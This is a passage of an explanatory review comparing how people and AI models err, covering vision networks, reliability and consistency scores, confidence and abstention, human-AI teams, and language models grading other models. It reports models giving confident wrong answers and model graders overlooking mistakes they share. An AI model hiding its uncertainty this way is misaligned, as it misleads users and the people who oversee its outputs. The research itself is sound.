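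Some examples suggest why the mistakes differ. The networks classified a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people saw that its overall structure was wrong for a matchstick. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which has roughly the outline and colour of a lampshade, but the networks could use the pattern on its body. These examples fit the idea that people rely more on structure and networks on detail. However, this interpretation comes from looking at selected images after the experiment, which did not vary texture and structure separately.

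It's also unknown what people do with the extra time. They may collect more information about the image, send signals back to earlier stages of their visual system for more processing, or move their eyes to look at different parts. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that the brain processes behind eye movements take at least 150 milliseconds to begin, so eye movements can't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. CORnet-S, the network modelled on the primate visual system, does feed signals back through its layers, yet its mistakes on the conflicting pictures were no closer to people's than ResNet-50's were, so this kind of feedback is not enough on its own to make a network's mistakes more like people's.

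Gemini's result shows that models can cope with unusual poses. Gemini's training data may have included more of them, or the model may have compared the two names with the image, as people can. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Slips, tiredness and memory

People also make mistakes that have little to do with the item. With unlimited time, they missed about 2% of the upright objects, while four of the five networks got every one right. Ollikka and colleagues think that people mostly pressed the wrong key or misunderstood the names. When a test is this easy, a small gap in accuracy is almost no evidence of whether people or networks see better.

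Wolff and colleagues expect longer viewing to change which images people miss, because people can move their eyes around an image that stays on the screen. This change would be hard to measure with κ, because slips make up more of people's mistakes at longer viewing times.

Researchers shuffle the items because people get tired, but none of these experiments measured how many mistakes tiredness causes, for example by varying only the length of a session.

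The evidence that limited memory causes some of the difference is weaker still. The less practised person in the 2014 ImageNet comparison often overlooked the right category among 1,000, but limited memory and lack of practice would explain this equally well. An experiment could distinguish between them by giving equally practised people lists of different lengths.

### Training models on human judgements

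Another way to test a cause is to train a model to be more like people in one respect, then check whether its mistakes change. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) did this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, looking at which parts of an image people and models rely on to recognize objects. Players of an online game had marked the areas they thought most important on nearly 200,000 photographs, and the researchers compared these areas with the pixels that most affected each network's answer.

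In a comparison of which areas of an image 84 networks and people rely on, the best network's match with people was 38% of the match between two groups of people. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network, reached only 22%. Adding a penalty during training for relying on different areas from people raised a vision transformer's match from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its accuracy on ImageNet by 4%.

In a second test, people and networks had to say whether a picture showed an animal when only some of the important pixels were visible. The retrained transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels in much the same way as people's, even though the researchers hadn't trained it to do this. These results show that a model can rely on the same areas as people without losing accuracy. But the main results don't include κ, and a person and a model could rely on the same part of a picture and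 still mistake it for different things.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) further trained a vision transformer on recordings of where people look. Its attention then matched people's significantly better than the attention of the original model or of control models trained on shuffled data, so the improvement came from the human data and not just from more training. The improvement was largest on images where people differed in where they looked. These results measure where the model attends, not which images it gets wrong.

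Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues argue in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025) that standard training teaches a model to separate similar things, such as breeds of dog, but not to organise broader groups, such as animals and plants. In one vision transformer's internal representation, for instance, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

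The researchers first adjusted one model to predict which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out. They then used it to label many new sets of three photographs and trained other models on those labels. Before this training, those models matched the most common human choice 36% to 57% of the time when the objects came from very different categories, compared with 33% for guessing. Afterwards, they matched it 66% to 69% of the time. Their uncertainty also correlated more closely with the time people took to answer.

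Retraining also improved accuracy. Given one labelled example of each category, the retrained models classified new images more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. They gained up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often get wrong and people usually get right. People probably recognise the extra photographs that the models now recognise, so this gain is indirect evidence that the models' mistakes became more human-like. The main results don't include a direct test, which would compare the retrained models' remaining mistakes with people's, item by item.

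## Does equal accuracy mean equal reliability?

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, which also depends on which cases they get wrong and whether those failures can be predicted. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best current models give fairly consistent results on repeated tries but are worse at indicating which of their answers are wrong. People are inconsistent and overconfident too, but researchers have rarely given people and models the same reliability tests.

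### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used safety standards for aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars to work out what reliability should mean for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They divide it into four parts:

- Consistency means getting the same result when the system repeats a task under the same conditions.
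- Robustness means doing about as well when conditions change slightly, such as when a user rewords a request or a tool stops responding.
- Predictability means that users can foresee failures, for example because the system reports low confidence or declines to answer.
- Safety, which they use in a narrow sense, means a limit on how much damage a failure does.

A system that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but if a system makes some mistakes, its accuracy doesn't determine any of the four aspects of reliability. Some uses don't need all four. For example, a brainstorming tool that consistently produces the same ideas isn't much help.

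### Two systems that are right 90% of the time

Suppose two systems each get 90% of a large set of questions right. The steady system always fails the same tenth, while the erratic system has a one-in-ten chance of failing any given question each time someone asks it.

| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right on all of five tries | 90% | 59% |
| Questions right on at least one of five tries | 90% | Over 99.9% |
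| Wrong answers if the user takes the majority of three tries | 10% | At most 2.8% |
| Tasks with ten randomly chosen steps, all of which must be right | 35% always succeed and 65% always fail | Each succeeds 35% of the time |

If a system always fails on the same questions, a user who knows which ones can give those to a person and trust the system's other answers. An equally accurate system that fails erratically could get any question wrong, so the user has to check everything. But asking the erratic system again helps, because it rarely gets a question wrong twice in three tries, while the consistent system repeats its mistake.

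Rabanser and colleagues prefer failures that recur on the same questions, because developers can fix them or put safeguards around them. But developers can do this only after someone finds those questions. Until then, the system may look more trustworthy than it is, because its wrong answers never change.

On a ten-step task, the chance that the erratic system gets every step right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The steady system's result depends on how the questions it gets wrong are spread across tasks. Suppose those questions are all currency conversions. If every task includes one conversion, every task fails. If each task has ten steps of a single kind, only the tasks made up of conversions fail, and 90% succeed.

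Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in a blog post introducing the paper that unpredictable failures will stop mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. If failures at each step are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time at 99% accuracy per step and about 99% of the time at 99.9%.

### Are AI mistakes scattered?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that people's mistakes come at the edges of their knowledge, cluster by topic and increase with tiredness, and that people who make them will often admit to not knowing the subject. They claim that language models' mistakes are spread almost evenly across topics, and that the models are just as confident when wrong as when right. Safeguards designed for human mistakes, such as rotating casino dealers before they tire,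 may therefore miss the models' mistakes. Schneier and Sanders rely on examples, and concede that people, like models, can be sensitive to wording, as opinion polls show.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) provide the main early evidence on both claims in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday tasks such as reformatting text, using 15 wordings of each type of request. They rated each question's difficulty by asking volunteers how likely people were to get it wrong.

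Models did worse on the questions that people expected to be harder, and the correlation was high in almost every case. This is strong evidence that their mistakes are not evenly spread. But the models also failed some very easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and no model in the LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy on the easiest level of any task. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail at "Add 3913 and 92" until the user types "3913 + 92 =" instead.

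The study more clearly supports the claim about missing warnings. Older models often gave no usable answer to a question they couldn't handle, while newer ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4 almost never declined to answer, and models generally didn't decline more often as questions got harder. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones, except on easy additions and some anagrams, which are simple to check.

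All of these models date from 2020 to 2023. Li and colleagues' 2025 exam results look better, since the models they tested rarely missed questions that students found easy. The few mistakes in a more recent test, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, also clustered by topic. Most were on questions that required probability calculations or concerned unsettled science, and different models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. So calling models' mistakes "scattered" overstates how much they differ from people's, although people would not expect some of the failures.

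### Guessing where a model will fail

Users choose which tasks to give a model, often after seeing only a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that this can make a better model perform worse in practice than a weaker one.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users give the first model only arithmetic, and it is always right. After seeing the second model solve multivariable problems, they assume it can do all calculus. If they give it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable problems, a third of its answers are wrong.

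To measure such assumptions, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements. Each person estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these changes and compared the predicted beliefs with eight models' actual answers.

When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the models tested, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, it scored lowest, at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

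The evidence for that ranking is weak, because all eight scores under the stricter rule were between 0.379 and 0.392. At that weighting, the score mostly measures how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means people gave the model roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions, whether it was small or large. The survey covered only language models, so it doesn't show whether people are better at predicting each other's mistakes.

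### Repeated and reworded tasks

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 agents five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and the other of simulated customer service. They set the models' deliberate randomness to zero wherever the software allowed it, but results still varied, because of details such as how the servers round numbers. If *p* is the share of the five runs that succeed, the consistency score for a task is

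consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The steady system in the example would score 1, and the erratic system would average about 0.71 over five runs.

The first version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave any task with mixed results a score of zero, so the range of 30% to 75% in the blog post is out of date. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the corrected scores, which range from 0.55 to 0.87. Here are five of the 15 agents:

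| Accuracy | Consistency | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Telling successes from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The last two agents have almost the same accuracy but different consistency. Suppose every task either gives the same result each time, which scores 1 for consistency, or is a coin toss, which averages 0.2 over five runs. Then about 56% of tasks would be coin tosses for the agent that scored 0.55 and about 41% for the one that scored 0.67. For the most consistent agent in the table, 16% would be. Rabanser and colleagues call the agents' consistency modest, but by this calculation the best agents are closer to the steady system than to the erratic one.

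Robustness to rewording is accuracy on reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals. An agent that scores 0.90 and gets 80% of the original requests right would get about 72% of the reworded ones right. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across the 15 agents, so testing with only one wording can overstate accuracy by several points. The agents handled tool failures much better than rewording.

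Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose quickly over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only slightly. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of work. Several of the 12 models it tested were nearly perfect whenever they finished the task but failed to finish it on at least one of three runs.

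### Are people more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues tested only models, so there is no human score to compare with the agents' 0.55 to 0.87. People clearly vary on tasks with right and wrong answers, as the students in Evilsizer and colleagues' hearing experiment did between the two halves of the trials.

The closest comparisons between people and models use questionnaires, which have no right answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave language models the roles of 30 survey respondents and repeated the survey 20 times. The published consistency figure for people who retake a survey is 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 31 models ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, and 23 of them scored at least 0.78. This comparison probably favors the models, because people may change their minds between surveys, while a model starts afresh each time.

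Whether a model seems reliable can depend on how the test is changed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used tests of attitudes such as sexism, and most models were about as consistent as people across different versions of a test. But the models often changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

### Confidence

A system's confidence can be accurate on average without helping anyone find its mistakes. Calibration measures whether confidence matches accuracy, so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Sensitivity measures whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the steady system reported 90% confidence on every question, it would be perfectly calibrated but have no sensitivity. The erratic system couldn't give a useful warning in advance, because its risk of error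 is the same on every question.

Sensitivity, in the last column of the agent table, is the chance that an agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in finding its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models, but sensitivity had not clearly improved on the research tasks.

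People are better calibrated than some models with similar accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered yes-or-no questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They were right 66% of the time and estimated 70%, while models of similar accuracy overestimated their accuracy by far more. People gave odds of 50:50 for nearly 35% of their answers. But when they were completely certain, they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

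People's confidence also responds more to difficulty. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, note that people tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The confidence of three models from 2024 changed less with difficulty. When they asked the models for a confidence score first and the answer separately, the models became less overconfident and their scores followed difficulty more closely.

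People do not do better in every study. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which people and language models were both overconfident, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Results also depend on how confidence is measured, because a model's stated confidence can differ from the probabilities it calculates for each answer.

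It's also unclear whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that one model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's success about as well as its own. Such an estimate can still warn users about hard questions, but not about a weakness that only one model has.

### Declining to answer

Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so guessing never lowers the score. A test could instead give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount, such as 0.75, for declining. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier test of this rule on four leading models. They declined more often as the reward for declining rose, but at rewards of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored less than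 if they had declined every question. This means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a reward of 0.75, and fewer than 90% at 0.9.

Some newer models decline to answer far more often. *FinCutBench* (2026) used 1,800 four-option finance questions from January to September 2026, a period that the models' training data probably covers poorly. The models answered two versions of every question, one with a forced choice and one with "I don't know" as an extra option, and repeated each version three times.

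| Model | Accuracy when forced to choose | Questions declined | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's result contradicts the claim that models give no sign when they don't know an answer, at least when a user gives them the option to decline. But with that option, Astra answered only 3.5% of the questions correctly, instead of 53.8%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, answering every question is slightly better. Declining becomes better once the harm is about 9% greater than the good.

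Terra's warnings were much less useful, since it was wrong on nearly half of the questions it chose to answer.

Models also sometimes have the answer when they decline to give it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) removed the "Unknown" option from questions on which models had chosen it. The models were then right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming they guessed blindly whenever they didn't have the answer, they had it for about a third of these questions.

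These tests compare models with one another, so they don't show whether people are better than models at judging when to decline to answer. The Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* can't settle this either, because only one person took part and the models left blanks mostly when they ran out of space for reasoning.

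## Is it better for a model to share our mistakes or to make different ones?

Different mistakes are more useful if someone can tell who is right when a person and a model disagree. Formulas that combine the two sets of answers can often do this. But people who make the final decision with a model's advice do worse, on average, than the person or the model alone, whichever is more accurate. Mistakes like our own have advantages too, mostly where nobody can check every answer.

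### The case for familiar mistakes

People can plan for mistakes they would make themselves. Suppose a pharmacy requires a second check on two drugs because its staff confuse their similar names. That check would also catch the mistake if a model made it, but not if the model confused two drugs that nobody expected to be confused. Users also have to guess which tasks a model will fail, and they guess better if it fails where a person would.

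Familiar mistakes may also do less damage to trust. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) cites research showing that people react much more negatively to unnatural mistakes and are more forgiving of mistakes that are predictable or resemble human reasoning. Most people would forgive a model for calling a husky a malamute, but not for calling a dog a cat. People who abandon a tool that is better than they are because of one strange mistake lose its help on everything else.

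The weakness of this argument is that mistakes that are easy to forgive can also be easy to miss, because a reviewer who would have given the same wrong answer will probably approve it.

### The case for different mistakes

Suppose a person and a model each get 90% of questions right. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. Nine in ten of the model's mistakes then fall on questions the person gets right, so the two answers differ and someone can check the question again.

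If κ is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions, and disagreement flags fewer than half of the model's mistakes. For two equally accurate answerers, the share it flags is

share flagged = accuracy × (1 − κ)

| κ | Both wrong | They disagree | Model's mistakes flagged | Accuracy if someone settles every disagreement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 63% | 96.3% |
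| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The table assumes that when the person and the model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, disagreement flags those questions too, but neither answer is right.

Complementarity is the gain from combining two answerers, and the last column shows the most it can be. To get all of it, someone has to know which answer is right when the two disagree. If they toss a coin, accuracy stays at 90% whatever κ is. If they choose correctly in 70% of disagreements, accuracy is 93.6% with independent mistakes and 91.8% with a κ of 0.5.

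The two positions don't completely conflict, because one is mostly about the kind of mistake a model makes and the other about which questions it gets wrong. Two proofreaders who both make the familiar mistake of overlooking typing errors can still correct each other if they overlook different ones.

### Combining answers by formula

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested the view that it is better for a model to make different mistakes from ours. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people about noisy photographs of 16 kinds of object, and compared them with the answers of five convolutional networks. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers combined the answers in pairs using a statistical model that gives more weight to an answer when the person or network is more confident in it.

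They also estimated the correlation across images between the confidence of the two members of a pair. It was about 0.4 for a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Pairing a person with a network therefore added more new information than pairing two people or two networks. Adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the network was less accurate than the person.

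A person paired with a network did better than either two people or two networks only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy. The researchers calculated that the gap in accuracy could be wider if the person's and the network's mistakes were unrelated, but that it would still have a limit. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes helped less than pairing them with another person.

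On the noisiest photographs, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the formula used only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used both sets of confidence ratings and corrected for each side's typical confusions.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) extended this to questions with thousands of possible answers. The researchers used 2,133 written patient cases and 40,762 diagnoses from physicians on an online training platform, and gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each physician or model could list several diagnoses in order. The researchers scored a diagnosis 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, then multiplied that score by a weight based on how accurate its source had been on other cases.

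For example, suppose a model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician lists only the blood clot. With equal weights, pneumonia scores 1 and the blood clot scores 1.5, so the combined diagnosis is a blood clot.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician improved all of them. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, and groups of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. When the models were wrong, they shared a wrong first diagnosis with each other more often than with a physician.

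The physicians' and models' mistakes were still far from independent. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they did clearly worse on the cases that models missed. The published figures imply a κ of about 0.3 between a physician and either the best or the worst model.

These results probably overstate the gain in a real clinic. Zöller and colleagues call the improvement they found an upper bound, because editors may have chosen the cases for their teaching value and left out common, simple ones. The models were also asked for five diagnoses while a physician could give only one, which makes physicians look less accurate. All five models are now several generations old, and a stronger model would leave physicians fewer mistakes to correct.

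### When a person makes the final decision

In both of these experiments, a formula combined answers that people and models had given separately. In practice, a person usually sees the model's answer and decides what to do with it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

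| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice helped people, but on average it would have been better to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. The first row is a weak test of teamwork because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people can improve just by always following the advice of a more accurate system. That raises the question of why people are involved at all, unless there are legal or ethical reasons.

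A less accurate person finds it hard to improve on a model. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 72, only the model is right on 18, only the person is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2. Always following the model gives 90 right answers. To beat that, the person has to choose the right answer on more than 18 (69%) of the 26 questions where only one of them is right. Choosing at random on those questions gives 85 right answers on average.

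Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that fits this picture. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. On recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Assuming people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, people chose the right answer in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI over hotel reviews, but needed 69% to beat the AI alone. With birds they chose the right answer in about 86% of disagreements, and needed only 61% to beat their own score working alone.

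Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it directly, that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People can go wrong by accepting the AI's suggestions without looking further or by ignoring good advice because they distrust machines. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

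People may have had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else the same, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

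Trials with doctors also show people missing gains that a model could offer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

A different way of working recovered some of the gain in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the clinicians who used it wasn't statistically significant. The trial therefore shows that the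 summary helped clinicians, but not that they did better than the AI.

Another option is to split the work in advance and give the person and the model the parts each does better. Only three of the 106 experiments tested this. Their average result was positive, but there were too few to draw a conclusion.

### Models that check models

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade or supervise another, which saves human effort. This works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and the evidence suggests that their mistakes overlap a great deal.

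Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. Tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys could explain part of this overlap.

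A model that grades by its own answers can't detect the mistakes it shares with the model it is grading. Suppose a grader is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a weaker model is right on 70 of those 90 and misses everything else. If the two give the same wrong answer on 6 of the 10 questions they both miss, the grader marks 76 answers as correct instead of 70. A model better than the grader can get too low a score, because the grader marks it wrong whenever it is right and the grader isn't. Kim and colleagues found both effects and recommend checking each grader against human-verified answers for each model it grades.

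Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when models graded written answers without a key. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

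Differences between models also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weaker model's answers, the stronger one improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. They also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so the newest models may be the least useful for checking one another.

Adding more graders barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, three sets of 1,000 questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. They calculated how many independent graders the panel was worth:

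effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between their mistakes, which equals κ when two graders are equally accurate. The 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, which implies a correlation of 0.43 to 0.49. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula always gives fewer than two votes, however many graders there are.

The researchers also had 100 human answers to each question, and people often disagreed. The panel's mix of answers was about as close to the full human mix as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would be. They projected that doubling the panel to 64 models would raise that number of people by at most about 0.1.

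Choosing a more varied panel of models helped more than adding models to it. The researchers could always raise both the accuracy and the diversity of a panel of the five or seven most accurate models by replacing one or two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the researchers chose the panels using the same questions they scored them on, so the gains on new questions could be smaller. The models also had to answer in one word, and graders that can reason first might share fewer mistakes.

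More varied mistakes don't always make up for lower accuracy. When Kim and colleagues simulated employers using models to rank job applicants, employers hired the best-suited people most often by using the latest models, even though these models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random mix of models. But when employers' judgements are alike, they can all reject the same people. With 20 employers each interviewing their top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with under 1% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor fits for the job.

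### Correcting only the non-human mistakes

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates propose leaving a model's human-like mistakes alone and correcting the non-human ones, which they regard as the dangerous ones. Their method adds two small classifiers to an image-recognition model. The first uses the model's probabilities to predict whether its answer is wrong, and the second predicts whether the mistake is non-human. If both predictions are yes, the method switches to the most probable label in the opposite group, for example from a benign skin lesion to a malignant one.

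The researchers defined a non-human mistake as one that crosses a boundary between groups, such as cat and dog or benign and malignant, and a human-like mistake as one that stays within a group. They didn't ask people to label the images. On 1,512 photographs of skin lesions, the method cut non-human mistakes by 34%, from 220 to 145.

| Mistake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
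| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Wrong label within the right group | 94 | 105 |
| Total | 314 | 250 |

All of the reduction came from fewer false alarms. The method missed three more cancers than the original model, so it does more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. It did better on prostate tissue, where missed cancers fell from 136 to 115 and false alarms from 55 to 52.

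The assumption that non-human mistakes are the severe ones is weak. Calling a cat a dog is strange but usually harmless, and doctors sometimes mistake a malignant lesion for a benign one. The researchers accept that people make some of the mistakes they call non-human, but they argue that the method still works because it targets harmful mistakes. In that case, harm defines the target, and whether a person would make the mistake is irrelevant. The definition also counts confusing two grades of prostate cancer as a mild, human-like mistake, even though the grades indicate how severe the cancer is.

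Whether it is worth correcting the mistakes a model makes but people don't depends on whether a person checks its answers. Suppose a person and a model each miss 10 of 100 questions and share only one miss. Correcting five of the model's other nine mistakes raises its accuracy to 95%, which helps if nobody reviews its work. If the person reviews every answer and settles each disagreement correctly, they would have caught those five mistakes anyway but would still miss the shared one, so correcting the shared one would help more.

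## How can mistakes be weighted by severity?

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's correction method made fewer mistakes on skin lesions than the original model but missed three more cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. One way to settle such questions is to give each type of mistake a severity weight, which is a number for how much one mistake of that type counts, and add up the results:

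expected harm = Σ rate × weight

Expected harm is the sum, over all types of mistake, of each type's rate multiplied by its severity weight. The rate is how often the person or model makes that type of mistake per case. If every weight is 1, expected harm equals the error rate.

### The break-even weight

Suppose a person and a model each handle the same 1,000 cases. The person makes 58 minor mistakes and 2 severe ones, and the model makes 32 minor mistakes and 8 severe ones. The model is more accurate (96% against 94%). The table shows the total harm for different weights on a severe mistake, with each minor mistake weighted 1.

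| Weight of a severe mistake | Person's total | Model's total | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | Model |
| 3 | 64 | 56 | Model |
| 5 | 68 | 72 | Person |
| 10 | 78 | 112 | Person |
| 25 | 108 | 232 | Person |

The ranking flips at the weight *w* that makes the two totals equal:

58 + 2*w* = 32 + 8*w*, so *w* = 26 / 6 ≈ 4.3

This break-even weight equals the difference in minor mistakes between the person and the model, divided by the difference in severe ones. If a study reports it, readers can reach their own conclusion. For example, anyone who thinks a severe mistake is as bad as ten minor ones should prefer the person. The figure of 26 false alarms per missed cancer for the skin-lesion method comes from the same calculation.

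If the model made fewer mistakes of both kinds, it would do less harm whatever the weights, so there would be no break-even weight. With three or more levels of severity, there is no single break-even weight, but a side that makes fewer mistakes at or above every level does less harm under any weights that rise with severity. In the example, the model makes fewer mistakes in total (40 against 60) but more that are severe (8 against 2), so the weights determine which side does less harm.

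### Distance between categories

For images, researchers can take weights from a hierarchy of categories. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) takes its hierarchies from WordNet, a database that groups nouns by meaning, and from a biological classification of species. It defines the severity of a mistake as the height of the lowest group that contains both the right and wrong answers. In a simple hierarchy where huskies and malamutes are dogs, dogs and cats are mammals, and mammals and sofas are things, calling a husky a malamute scores 1, calling it a tabby cat scores 2 and calling it a sofa scores 3.

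By this measure, well-known ImageNet models made far fewer mistakes as the years went by, but the mistakes that remained were about as severe as before. Bertinetto and colleagues then trained a network to care more about the broad group and less about the exact category. These are the results on 608 ImageNet categories:

| Emphasis on broad groups | Error rate | Average severity of a mistake | Error rate × severity |
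|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Weak | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
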